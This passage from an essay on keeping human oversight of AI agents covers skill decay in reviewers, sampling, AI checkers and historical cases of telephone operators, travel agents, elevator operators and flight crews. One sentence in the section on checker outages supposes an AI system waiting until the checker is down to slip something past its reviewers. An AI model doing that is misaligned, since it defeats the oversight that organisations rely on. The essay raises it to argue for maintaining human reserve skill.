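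The fall is large, about a fifth of the original rate, but its cause is disputed. Researchers have challenged the causal reading in published correspondence, and Bauer points out that the paper now carries a formal correction. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain that an observational study like this one can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. A doctor who is used to help may look less carefully without having lost the skill, in which case a reminder might work better than retraining.

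Other studies suggest that AI can keep people from gaining a skill in the first place. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites one in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new code library were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. In another, school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once the tutor was removed, they scored lower than classmates who had never had it. These results apply more directly to future overseers than to experienced ones.

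Singh and colleagues built the model that later work uses to estimate how much practice people need. An AI system fails with probability π, and a worker less capable than the AI takes over when it does. The company decides how much of the work to route through her the rest of the time. She loses skill at a rate γ when the AI does the work and gains it at a rate φ when she takes part. To keep her skill constant, the share of the work that goes through her must be

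γ / (φπ + γ)

As failures become rarer, π falls and this share rises. If γ and φ are equal, she must take part in 77% of the work when the AI fails 30% of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. Using the model from Singh and colleagues, Bauer puts the share at 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%. A hospital whose radiologists still worked 92% of cases themselves would save little labour by using AI.

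In the version with a single employer, the worker's skill is valuable only when the AI fails, so a company that expects fewer failures involves her less. It has less reason to pay for her practice, even though she needs more of it. Competition for staff can offset this, because people prefer jobs that build skills they can take elsewhere. Singh and colleagues show that companies may then keep their more skilled workers involved to attract them.

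Whether the required share rises with reliability depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues assume that workers learn most from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, and nothing from one that never fails. Their general formula allows for other kinds of learning, and if people also learn from taking part in cases the AI handles correctly, the required share no longer depends on reliability. It stays at 50% when the rates of learning and forgetting are equal. A clerk who codes an invoice by hand surely learns something even when the agent would have got it right. Bauer's 92% is therefore better read as a warning that the required share may rise as AI becomes more reliable than as a staffing target.

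Gan and Gan study a different danger, in which an automated checker that normally helps the human reviewer stops working. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while it works, so the organisation invests less in giving reviewers practice. They compare organisations with checkers of different quality in a numerical illustration.

| Share of errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
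|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice. After a failure it starts rebuilding its people's skills, and within ten periods the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points.

On these figures, the better checker is usually still the better choice. Even if detection stayed at 21.5% throughout every outage, the organisation would catch more errors overall as long as the checker was out of service less than about 19% of the time. The average is misleading, though, if errors are especially harmful during outages or if someone can time them. Gan and Gan raise the second possibility for AI safety, since an AI system trying to get something past its reviewers would do best to wait until the checker was down.

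The proposed remedy is to set a minimum level of detection for outages and keep enough skill in reserve to meet it, because retraining after a failure comes too late. If training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their ability each period, the organisation has to start with 37% more ability than it needs. In the illustration, guaranteeing at least 50% detection adds about 15% to total costs with the best checker. Reviewers can also be more suspicious during an outage. Accepting false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5% raises initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill.

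Practice can come from outside ordinary work. American rules require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, practice specified emergencies every year (on a simulator where necessary), and take a yearly operating test. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice works better than traditional clinical training for specific medical skills. Catalini and colleagues object that a machine can learn to do anything people can simulate perfectly. That limits simulation as a way of staying ahead of AI, but people who serve as a fallback only have to be good enough to take over while the AI is unavailable.

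### Better tools, samples and help from AI

Better tools could weaken all four mechanisms by making each check quicker and more informative. A screen could show the clerk the invoice beside the purchase order and the bank details on file, all taken from the original records rather than the agent's summary. But the gain may be temporary. The clerk in the opening example stopped being worth her pay once the agent's error rate fell from 4% to 1%. A tool that halved the time she needed would make her worthwhile again, but only until the agent's error rate halved too. Human checking stays worthwhile at a fixed cost per error only if tools improve as fast as agents do.

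Another way to save is to check fewer items. Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable because the number of experts can't grow as fast as the number of agents. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and each check costs $4. Checking every payment would cost $40,000. An auditor who thoroughly checks 300 random payments for $1,200 and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, she must check 3,000 and find no errors. Rare errors are therefore expensive to measure as well as to reward, though sampling is still much cheaper than checking everything. Its main weakness is that it finds most bad payments after the money has gone or not at all, so it suits errors that the company can reverse or afford.

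The cheapest help with oversight is another AI system, such as the automated check that Claude Code now uses by default on most plans. Catalini and colleagues call AI verification of AI an illusion, because similar systems share blind spots and the second gives people false confidence in the first. Their model represents this with a large penalty for correlated errors, but the size of the penalty is an assumption.

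Shared blind spots make a second system less useful as a checker, but it still helps. Suppose an agent gets ten payments in 1,000 wrong. If the checker catches 90% of errors and its misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, about one bad payment gets through. If it can't detect half of the agent's errors and catches 90% of the rest, five or six get through. That is still a large improvement, but it is dangerous to believe that only one gets through. Planting known errors can reveal some of the checker's blind spots, and using other evidence, such as the supplier's own delivery records, can reduce them.

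AI assistance can also show a supervisor what the agent found and direct her to the cases that deserve her time, which helps with the reversed information and the boredom. But in Gan and Gan's illustration, this kind of checker leaves a weak human reserve. How much that matters depends on whether the work can wait. A company whose checker fails can hold its invoices for a day, so it doesn't need a clerk who can work without the checker. Catalini and colleagues recommend designing systems to fall back on safe, limited behaviour when oversight fails. A power station or an intensive-care ward can't always stop, so it has to keep paying for people who practise working without the checker.

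## Telephone operators and travel agents: jobs bypassed by direct access

Telephone operators and travel agents both operated systems that their customers couldn't use themselves. Dial telephones then let callers place their own calls, and booking websites let travellers make their own reservations. With AI agents, the system gains access to the user's world, whereas callers and travellers gained access to the system. In both cases, the two sides no longer need a person to pass things between them.

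### What an operator did

In a large American city in the early twentieth century, a caller who lifted the receiver lit a small lamp on a switchboard at the local telephone exchange. An operator at an "A" board asked what number he wanted, and he gave the name of an exchange and four digits. If her board reached that line, she connected him by plugging in a wire. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit. Some calls also needed a "tandem" operator to link two exchanges. The "A" operator then monitored the call, timed it and wrote a ticket for the bill.

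At busy times an "A" operator connected 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, whose history of AT&T draws on the company's archives. To work at that speed, operators had to know their board positions, the exchange names and the routes between exchanges. Other operators looked up numbers for callers who had only a name or address, set up long-distance connections, or stepped in when someone gave a bad number or a line failed.

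The operator mainly performed the first of an overseer's four functions, supplying context, because she knew how to reach a number and the caller didn't. She also did some checking, since she monitored calls and could help when one failed. She had no real say over whether a call should take place, and the telephone company was responsible for the service.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical telephone switch in 1889. He allegedly wanted to bypass his local operator, a competitor's wife who was redirecting his calls. Whether or not the story is true, operators could redirect calls this way until callers could dial numbers themselves.

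Strowger's system later used a rotary dial. Each turn sent electrical pulses down the line, and these moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. Callers now looked up and dialed numbers themselves, but the company still needed another way to time calls, write bills and help callers in trouble.

### Ninety years to automate one task

AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902. Its early trials produced no real savings and no better service, and the machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. That year its engineers recommended dial service for large cities with several exchanges, where they expected it to replace 70% to 80% of operators. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last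 manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, switched to dialling in June 1978, nearly 90 years after Strowger invented the automatic exchange.

Poor technology explains part of the delay in the first thirty years, but Feigenbaum and Gross think AT&T also held back because so much of its business depended on the operator. For example, callers used to say the name of an exchange aloud, and a dial with ten digits couldn't transmit a name. AT&T eventually put letters beside the digits so callers could dial a three-character prefix for the exchange. Switching a city to dialing therefore meant new telephones, numbers and directories.

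Billing had to change too, because the "A" operator had written the tickets. Regulators had to approve new prices, exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes a new building, and subscribers had to learn to dial, which some resented. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) puts the preparation for one exchange at two to three years, although the changeover took only a few minutes.

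Feigenbaum and Gross model this with one central task, such as switching, that forms part of every other activity in the business. Each activity then consists of the central task and one task of its own, and its cost is

1 − ½αm − β (if people do both tasks or machines do both)

1 − ½αm (if a person does one and a machine the other)

Here m is the number of the two tasks that machines do, α is the saving from automating both, and β is the benefit of doing both in the same way. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, an activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks. Automating only switching raises the cost to 0.90, so the company loses money even if the machines are free. Automating both tasks lowers the cost to 0.65, before counting the price of the machines. Whenever β is more than half of α, automating switching alone loses money, and the company must either automate both tasks or wait for better machines.

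The packaging clerk's approval could have the same kind of protection. If the month-end accounts, the auditors' records and the procedure for supplier complaints all rely on her approval, removing it would save $4 a payment but force the company to rebuild all three. The need to rebuild them would delay her removal, but it wouldn't make her better at catching mistakes.

### Why small towns waited longest

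Interlocking tasks better explain why AT&T was slow to start automating than why it took so long to finish. The company developed a repeatable procedure for converting a city to automatic switching, but it still needed almost sixty years after Norfolk to complete the network. The Depression and the wartime copper shortage explain only part of that time. The main reason was that automatic switching was at first cost-effective only in larger markets, so smaller towns waited until the equipment improved or their populations grew.

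A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 499,500 for a town with 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for a city with 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much by automating. Their data fit the prediction that large cities would automate first. By 1940, dial service had reached 98% of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when its telephone service was automated.

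But the assumption about costs probably exaggerates the strain, because operators handled only the calls people made, not every call they could have made. The US industry had 12.7 employees per million calls in both 1907 and 1922, although the number of calls had more than doubled and AT&T had barely begun to install dials. This is a national average, so service may still have been getting harder to run in the biggest cities while it got easier elsewhere.

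Although AT&T was a monopoly, it had a reason to spend on equipment instead of wages, because regulators based its prices partly on a return on capital. This counts against the simpler explanation that it automated slowly because it faced little competition. Britain and Australia, where state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones, were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

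Local managers also had some discretion. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dialling in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Technology and market size alone would not have predicted that fourteen-year gap.

Working in a small market should protect human overseers of AI for less time than it protected telephone operators. Every town needed its own switching equipment, but a software company that has built an agent can supply it to a firm with ten invoices a month at little extra cost. The firm still has to connect the agent to its own records and procedures, so interlocking tasks may keep delaying automation after small market size no longer does.

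### What became of the operators

By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. In the 1920 census, operators made up 65% of the nearly 215,000 telephone workers with a known occupation. Up to 40% of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

One study dated each city's switch to dialling from company records and local newspapers, then used censuses from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after. AT&T mostly hired young, white, American-born women as operators, and the number of them in the job fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch. The decline was harder to see nationally because the telephone network was growing. The industry had 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940.

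So the long delay came before callers gained direct access. When callers in a city gained it, most of the local switching jobs there disappeared at once. By 1935, predictions that operators' jobs would disappear had been failing for almost half a century, but an operator could still have lost hers the following year.

Many women changed their names when they married, which made them difficult to follow between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross traced them using family trees from a genealogy website. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than they would otherwise have been, a drop of about a third. Women who had been over 25 suffered most, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying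 occupations.

Young women who entered the labour market later did better. Their employment rate didn't fall, because growth in secretarial work and lower-paid food service made up for the lost operator jobs. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that hadn't employed such workers before, which suggests employers found new uses for the labour. But in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, the job losses appear to have outweighed this growth.

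The recovery offers only limited reassurance about AI. Telephone operator jobs made up about 2% of young women's employment in the affected cities. The machines that replaced operators couldn't do the office work that employed the next generation, whereas AI agents can do much of it.

### The operator services that lasted

After a city switched to dialling, callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Telephone companies gave this more complex work to older and more experienced women. Young, white, American-born women made up 72% of the industry's operators in 1910 but only 28% in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross find that telephone companies employed slightly more managers and service inspectors after a switch, so some checking probably moved away from individual calls.

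Meanwhile, employers such as hospitals and hotels hired operators for their own switchboards. The number of operators outside the telephone industry rose from 2,400 in 1910 to 41,000 in 1940. A caller who dialed a hospital might not know which ward his mother was in, so he still needed somebody who knew the hospital. Few of the women who had lost their jobs moved to these switchboards.

AT&T customers began dialling their own long-distance calls across the country in 1951, starting in Englewood, New Jersey. For much longer, operators continued to search directories, charge calls to third parties, give refunds for bad connections and sometimes handle emergencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counted 46,420 telephone operators in the United States, 24 years after the changeover on Catalina. The number fell to 14,890 in the bureau's May 2011 survey.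 By 2025 it was 3,500, according to the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, which projects 2,500 for 2035.

A small part of the occupation lasted for decades after operators stopped switching local calls, because operators still provided context and help with exceptions. Giving refunds also took a little authority, but few callers would have needed an operator for that alone.

### How travel agents lost their commissions

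Until the mid-1990s, a traveller who wanted to compare flights usually asked a travel agent. The agent could look up many airlines' flights and fares, book a seat and issue the ticket through a terminal connected to a computer reservation system. The Los Angeles Times' *Delta Caps Travel Agent Commissions* (1995) reported that most big airlines relied on agents to ticket about eight in ten passengers.

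The airline paid the agent, normally 10% of the fare, so the advice seemed free to the passenger. Airlines didn't always want passengers to have this advice, because it sometimes sent them to a rival. The National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry (2002) explains in *The Travel Agency System Today* that agents' independent advice made it harder for an airline to keep customers loyal. The advice wasn't wholly independent, though, since large agencies earned bonuses for meeting an airline's sales targets.

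In February 1995 Delta capped its commissions, and other large airlines quickly followed. Flight International reported that commissions were Delta's third-largest expense, behind payroll and fuel. The table applies the successive commission rules to two invented domestic return tickets.

| From | Commission rule | On a $400 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 1995 | 10% | $40 | $80 |
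| February 1995 | 10%, up to $50 | $40 | $50 |
| September 1997 | 8%, up to $50 | $32 | $50 |
| October 1999 | 5%, up to $50 | $20 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, up to $20 | $20 | $20 |
| March 2002 | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

The first cut came before passengers could book online. Airline websites offered only information in 1995 and began taking bookings a year later. Electronic tickets, introduced in 1995, made online sales much more practical because airlines no longer had to deliver paper tickets.

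Agents had less power over the airlines than their share of sales suggested. Delta lost no agency business after its announcement. The airline TWA went back to paying full commissions for several months, but its sales didn't rise. Agents also brought an antitrust case that ended in an $86 million settlement, according to the interview *Paul Ruden* in Travel Weekly, but the airlines kept cutting commissions.

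Airlines then gave passengers reasons to bypass agents, such as bonus miles and cheaper fares available only online. According to Knowledge at Wharton, airlines had once paid agents partly to guide people who had never flown, but no longer felt they needed to. The share of tickets booked online rose from 7% in 1999 to 30% in 2002, according to *Impact of Changes in the Airline Ticket Distribution Industry* (2003), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

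Many passengers replaced the human agent with a software one. Online agencies such as Expedia and Travelocity sold about 43% of the airline tickets bought online, and the airlines' own sites sold the other 57%. Five large airlines set up a competing agency, Orbitz, partly because they didn't want these companies to become powerful new intermediaries. Personal AI agents could likewise free a user from one intermediary while making her dependent on the company that runs the agent.

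### What the surviving agents sell

The number of travel agencies fell from 23,937 in 1994 to 16,470 in June 2002. A recession and the attacks of September 11, 2001 also reduced travel, so direct access wasn't the only cause. But agencies' total commissions had peaked in 1997, while their air sales kept growing until 2000, so airlines had reduced what they paid agencies well before customers stopped using them.

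Employment of travel agents fell more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) counted 124,030 travel agents in 2000, the year agencies' air sales peaked. The bureau's May surveys counted 90,500 in 2004 and 67,490 in 2011. During the pandemic, the count fell to 55,180 in May 2020 and 37,190 in May 2021.

These surveys leave out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents*, which includes them, gives 82,800 agents for 2010. The 2026 edition gives 61,500 for 2025, of whom 12% were self-employed. That leaves about 54,000 employees, well above the pandemic low but less than half the number in 2000.

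The agents who remained had to turn to their customers for income. Fewer than 2.8% charged customers a fee before 1995, but *The Travel Agency System Today* cites a projection that 95% would charge for at least some airline tickets by 2002. A consultant found that fees of up to $25 put off few customers, but expected strong resistance to $40 on a leisure ticket. Once customers saw what an agent's help cost, they had a reason to ask whether they needed it for a simple return flight.

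Travel agents now sell holiday packages, tours, complicated itineraries and corporate travel. They visit hotels and resorts to be able to describe them from experience. They also explain passport and visa rules and make other arrangements when a trip goes wrong. Much of what they provide is context, including tacit knowledge about which hotel would suit which client. Sorting out a cancelled connection is closer to taking responsibility for the result, because the client has a particular person to call.

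The bureau expects almost no change in employment by 2035, when it projects 61,700 travel agents, though it warns that AI tools may limit demand. That forecast looks optimistic because personal AI agents can already search, remember preferences and make purchases. A client may soon need a human agent only for first-hand knowledge or for a problem the software can't resolve.

### How far the comparison with overseers goes

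| | Telephone operator | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | Knew how to reach a number | Knew fares, destinations and the client's wishes |
| Checking | Monitored calls and dealt with bad connections | Checked dates, times and travel documents |
| Authorising | Very little | Could issue tickets for airlines |
| Answering for the result | Mostly the company's job | Helped when a trip went wrong |
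| What kept some jobs alive | Context and help with unusual calls | Context and help with problems |
| Length of the delay | 89 years from the invention to the last AT&T changeover | About 15 years from online booking until employment had nearly halved |

Most operators kept their jobs until the telephone company gave callers direct access, then lost them almost immediately. Travellers gained direct access within a few years, but they changed their habits gradually and still wanted travel agents' help with difficult trips. The operators' history is probably the better guide for someone who relays information to an AI system if an employer can connect the system to its records on a fixed date. The travel agents' history fits better if each customer decides whether to stop using that person's services.

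Authority did little to protect either job. Travel agents could issue tickets, but that power came from the airlines, which could offer passengers another way to get them. An overseer whose only authority is a setting in her employer's payment software depends on her employer in a similar way. Authority that the employer can't take away, such as a signature required by law, would be stronger.

The comparison fails in an important respect because neither job existed mainly to stop the system from doing harm. A caller who reached the wrong number usually knew at once and could try again. A traveller who booked the wrong day bore most of the cost herself. Direct access moved the checking to the caller or traveller, who knew what she wanted and had a reason to get it right. When a company removes the packaging clerk, the supplier who may go unpaid because of a mistake doesn't automatically take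 over her checks, and he may not learn of the mistake for weeks.

Dials and booking sites also left the main decision to the user, who chose whom to ring or where to travel. An AI agent may choose the supplier, amount and date of a payment, so removing its overseer can mean that nobody has considered whether the payment should be made.

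## Elevator operators and aircraft crews: monitors removed and pilots kept

Elevator operators and flight engineers watched a machine partly to stop it from hurting people, so their work was closer to oversight than a telephone operator's was. Both jobs have almost disappeared. Airliners still carry two pilots, even though an autopilot does most of the flying.

### One occupation in 270

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. (The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives the more familiar figure of 270.) Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* adds that 32 others, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared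 because demand for them fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete.

Roughly 230 occupations survived sixty years of automation, which is good evidence that machines rarely take over everything a worker does but weak evidence about any single task. Bessen points out that nineteenth-century machines took over 98% of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, but cheaper cloth sold so well that the number of weaving jobs grew. A count of occupations would not show that most of the work had been automated. Likewise, if the packaging company stops asking its clerk to approve payments, the next census will still count her as a clerk.

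A whole role can also disappear while its occupation remains. The 1950 census counted airplane pilots and navigators together, so airlines could dismiss every navigator without removing an occupation from Bessen's list. An occupation also stays on the list if it loses nine-tenths of its workers, as telephone operators have.

Bessen also defines automation narrowly. He treats airline check-in kiosks as self-service rather than automation, because the work has moved to the customer. Elevators are a borderline case, since the passenger now presses the button, but machines took over the harder work of controlling the speed, stops and doors.

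### Elevators without attendants

Early operators drove the car with a hand lever and judged by eye when it was level with the floor. They opened and closed the doors, made sure nobody was caught in them, and often noticed who was coming into the building.

Inventors automated these tasks one at a time. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that held the platform if the rope broke, a danger no attendant could have dealt with. Push-button elevators existed by about 1900, and automatic levelling followed in about 1915. In 1924 the Otis company introduced a system that slowed the car and stopped it at the right floors, so the attendant only had to press buttons and work the doors. In 1950 the company installed elevators without attendants in a large office building in Dallas.

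Fox News, citing NPR, reports that Americans took five decades to become comfortable with automatic elevators. Distrust can't explain the whole delay, because early push-button cars answered only one call at a time. That worked in a small apartment house but not in a skyscraper during the morning rush. Tall buildings needed controls that could coordinate several cars, and until those existed, human operators did the job better.

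Riders' fears were reasonable too, because a closing door can crush someone and being stuck alone in a car is frightening. Manufacturers fitted locks that kept the car still while a door was open, and door edges that sprang back when they touched a passenger. They added a stop button, an alarm and a telephone, and some cars played recorded voices to calm people. Riders could still reach a person by telephone, but one person could answer calls from many buildings, whereas each car had previously needed its own attendant.

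According to a popular story, elevator operators lost their jobs because of a strike. In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen and other building workers in New York stopped work for several days, and office workers couldn't reach the upper floors. Landlords supposedly decided never to depend on operators again.

The dates support only a weak version of this story. New York still had about 35,000 elevator operators five years after the strike, and the number then fell by roughly 9% a year, to about 10,000 by 1963. The steep fall began when landlords could buy automatic controls good enough for a busy tower, and an early large installation was in Dallas, which the New York strike hadn't touched. The strike gave landlords a strong reason to want such controls and may have led some to order them sooner. Showing that it did more would require comparing New York with similar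 cities that had no strike.

### What the rest of the crew told the pilots

An airliner on a long route in the 1940s might carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Each of the three gave the pilots information they couldn't easily get themselves.

| Crew member | What he told the pilots | How pilots later got it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Weather, instructions and bearings, often received in Morse code | Voice radio within the pilots' reach |
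| Navigator | Position and course, worked out from stars, radio signals, speed and heading | Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements |
| Flight engineer | The state of the engines, fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure | Automatic controls, and screens that display faults |

In the 1920s, whether an airline added a radio operator to the crew depended partly on how easily the pilot could reach the radio, according to a history in *World* (1981), the staff magazine of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Airlines were already worried about the cost. In 1930 an executive at Colonial Airways, which was averaging about seven passengers a trip, called a crew of four "an economic absurdity".

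The flight engineer repaired and operated equipment as well as passing on readings. In 1933 Pan American put mechanics on its Latin American flights to make repairs at remote airfields, and on its later flying boats the engineer could reach the engines in mid-air. By 1940 the job was shifting toward operating and watching the aircraft's systems. The pilots' union counted 188 items needing attention in the cockpit of a DC-3, the standard pre-war airliner, and 445 in the four-engine DC-6. The Lockheed Constellation had 629, but its engineer looked after 395 of them, which left 234 for the pilots.

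This was a strong case for a third person, as long as he had work to do in the cockpit. After several fatal crashes in 1947, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made US air-safety rules, required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. According to the FAA's history, none of the crashes happened because the crew lacked a flight engineer. The rule also exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the aircraft involved in most of the crashes.

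The DC-6 was heavy enough that the board's rule required a flight engineer, but it had no station for one. He had to sit in a folding seat between the pilots, where he could not reach any dial or switch. American Airlines protested that he would only get in the way. The board replied that he could serve as an extra pair of eyes, although it had created the rule to fill a different job.

### The unions and the empty seat

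The board didn't specify whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot, so two unions fought over the job. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) at first refused to admit flight engineers, who formed their own union. In 1956, with jets about to arrive, ALPA began admitting them and demanded that everyone in a jet's cockpit be a qualified pilot.

ALPA argued that a third pilot could replace either of the others in an emergency. It also had jobs to protect. One new jet could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s with no more pilots than a single propeller aircraft, and nobody knew whether air travel would grow fast enough to employ everyone.

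American Airlines had promised the third seat to its mechanics and couldn't risk a pilots' strike, so it hired a fourth person. He sat in the observer's seat on full crew pay with nothing meaningful to do, and colleagues called him the "featherbird". Other airlines did the same. According to the FAA's history, the airlines needed nearly six years of labour turmoil and a presidential commission to get rid of the fourth seat. ALPA members helped by crossing the engineers' picket lines and taking their places.

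In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with an assessment of the crew's workload on each new aircraft. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year. In November 1966 ALPA adopted a policy of insisting on three pilots in new jet types, but the FAA approved the Boeing 737 for two in December 1967.

The 737 became the test case. In a 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA, a third crew member noticed more nearby aircraft and more missed procedures than either pilot did. In 1970 federal arbitrators ruled that United's 737s would have a three-person crew for the length of the next union contract, and three other airlines also adopted one. The third person again sat in the folding seat, and he couldn't have essential duties because a government inspector might claim the seat without notice.

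Aloha Airlines persuaded an arbitrator in 1971 that two pilots were enough to fly the 737 on its quiet routes in fair weather. Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977 and lost in 1979, which left United and Western as the only US airlines flying 737s with three-person crews.

### The task force of 1981

By then manufacturers were planning larger two-pilot jets, and an extra crew member could cost an airline about $200,000 a year per aircraft. When the FAA approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in 1980, ALPA members demonstrated outside the White House. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 and gave it 120 days to report.

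*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out the union's case for a third crew member. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, though it didn't claim that two were unsafe. It said that the work could overwhelm two people at busy moments, that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that crowded skies required a third person to keep watch. The third person could also deal with distractions or take over from a sick colleague. ALPA conceded that improvements might one day make the third crew member unnecessary.

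Manufacturers and most airlines replied that a third person with too little to do would get bored and distract the others. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

The task force compiled its own record of 230 accidents on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. The table lists 74 of them as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor.

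| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and it came mostly from turbulence injuries to passengers on Boeing 747s, injuries that a smaller crew wouldn't have prevented. Three-person crews did better in the bottom row. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. They concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable.

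Other evidence was more favorable to the third crew member. Two-person crews appeared to report more departures from their assigned altitude. When a three-person crew had seen another aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member spotted it first in 37% of cases, slightly more than an equal share despite a poorer view from that seat. But in a safety-board study of 12 accidents during approach or landing with three people in the cockpit, the third had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two. McLucas and colleagues also discounted United's 1969 study because everyone taking part had an interest in the result.

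Collisions were so rare that one decision about how to count them could change the result. Two-person DC-9s had four collisions that the crew might have avoided, or 0.29 per million departures, compared with 0.21 for three-person crews. The task force left out one of the four because an off-duty captain was riding in the folding seat, which lowered the two-person rate to 0.22.

The task force couldn't distinguish the safety records of two- and three-person crews, and inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". This goes a little too far, because a small benefit from a third person could easily go undetected with so few accidents. A large benefit would have been harder to miss, since two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures. The decision was reasonable on that evidence, but it also shows that a good safety record reveals little about the value of one particular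 monitor. Accident investigators had described what happened in each case, but none had considered whether another person would have helped.

### Redesigning the 767

Boeing had planned the first 767s with three-person cockpits. ALPA's leaders accepted the task force's verdict, airlines asked for two-person cockpits, and Boeing converted about thirty aircraft it had already begun building. The FAA certified the 767 with two pilots in July 1982. United, which had used three-person crews on its much smaller 737s, was the first airline to fly it.

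To remove the flight engineer, Boeing had to automate much of what he had controlled and put the remaining information on screens in front of the pilots. It told the task force that automatic systems would run and monitor the aircraft more reliably than a third crew member could. It also predicted that the 767's electronic flight displays would last 1,500 hours between failures, compared with 1,200 for the 747's older instruments.

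Labour relations still mattered in some places. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reported that the Australian airline Ansett had ordered its 767s with three crew stations. Elsewhere, engineers kept working on older aircraft until airlines retired them, so the job shrank over decades. People who oversee software can't count on such a slow decline, because a company can update every copy of an agent overnight.

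### Why the second pilot is harder to remove

When airlines cut cockpit crews from three people to two, they kept a second pilot who could check the one at the controls and take over from him. Cutting the crew to one removes both the check and the backup.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen, whose European study is described below, put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If such events are independent, the chance of losing both pilots over the same period is roughly one in a trillion, so the second pilot reduces the risk of having no pilot able to fly a millionfold. A third would reduce it by the same factor again, but the risk would already be negligible. The events may not be independent, because two pilots who eat the same bad fish may fall ill together. This is why airlines in 1981 were already giving crew members different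 meals.

Pilots' unions put more weight on checking. In *Flight Crew Complement*, the international federation IFALPA makes it a basic requirement that crew members monitor all of each other's safety-related actions. ALPA also argues, in Air Line Pilot's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, that technology can't adequately report the sounds, smells and vibrations that crews rely on. That may be true today, but it is a weaker argument than the one about checking, because better sensors could report these cues and one pilot can smell smoke as well as two.

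European rules also protect the second pilot's job by requiring two pilots on every passenger jet, as some laws require a minimum crew on trains. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider relaxing the rule, starting with long flights on which one pilot would sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone.

### The European study of reduced crews

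EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments.

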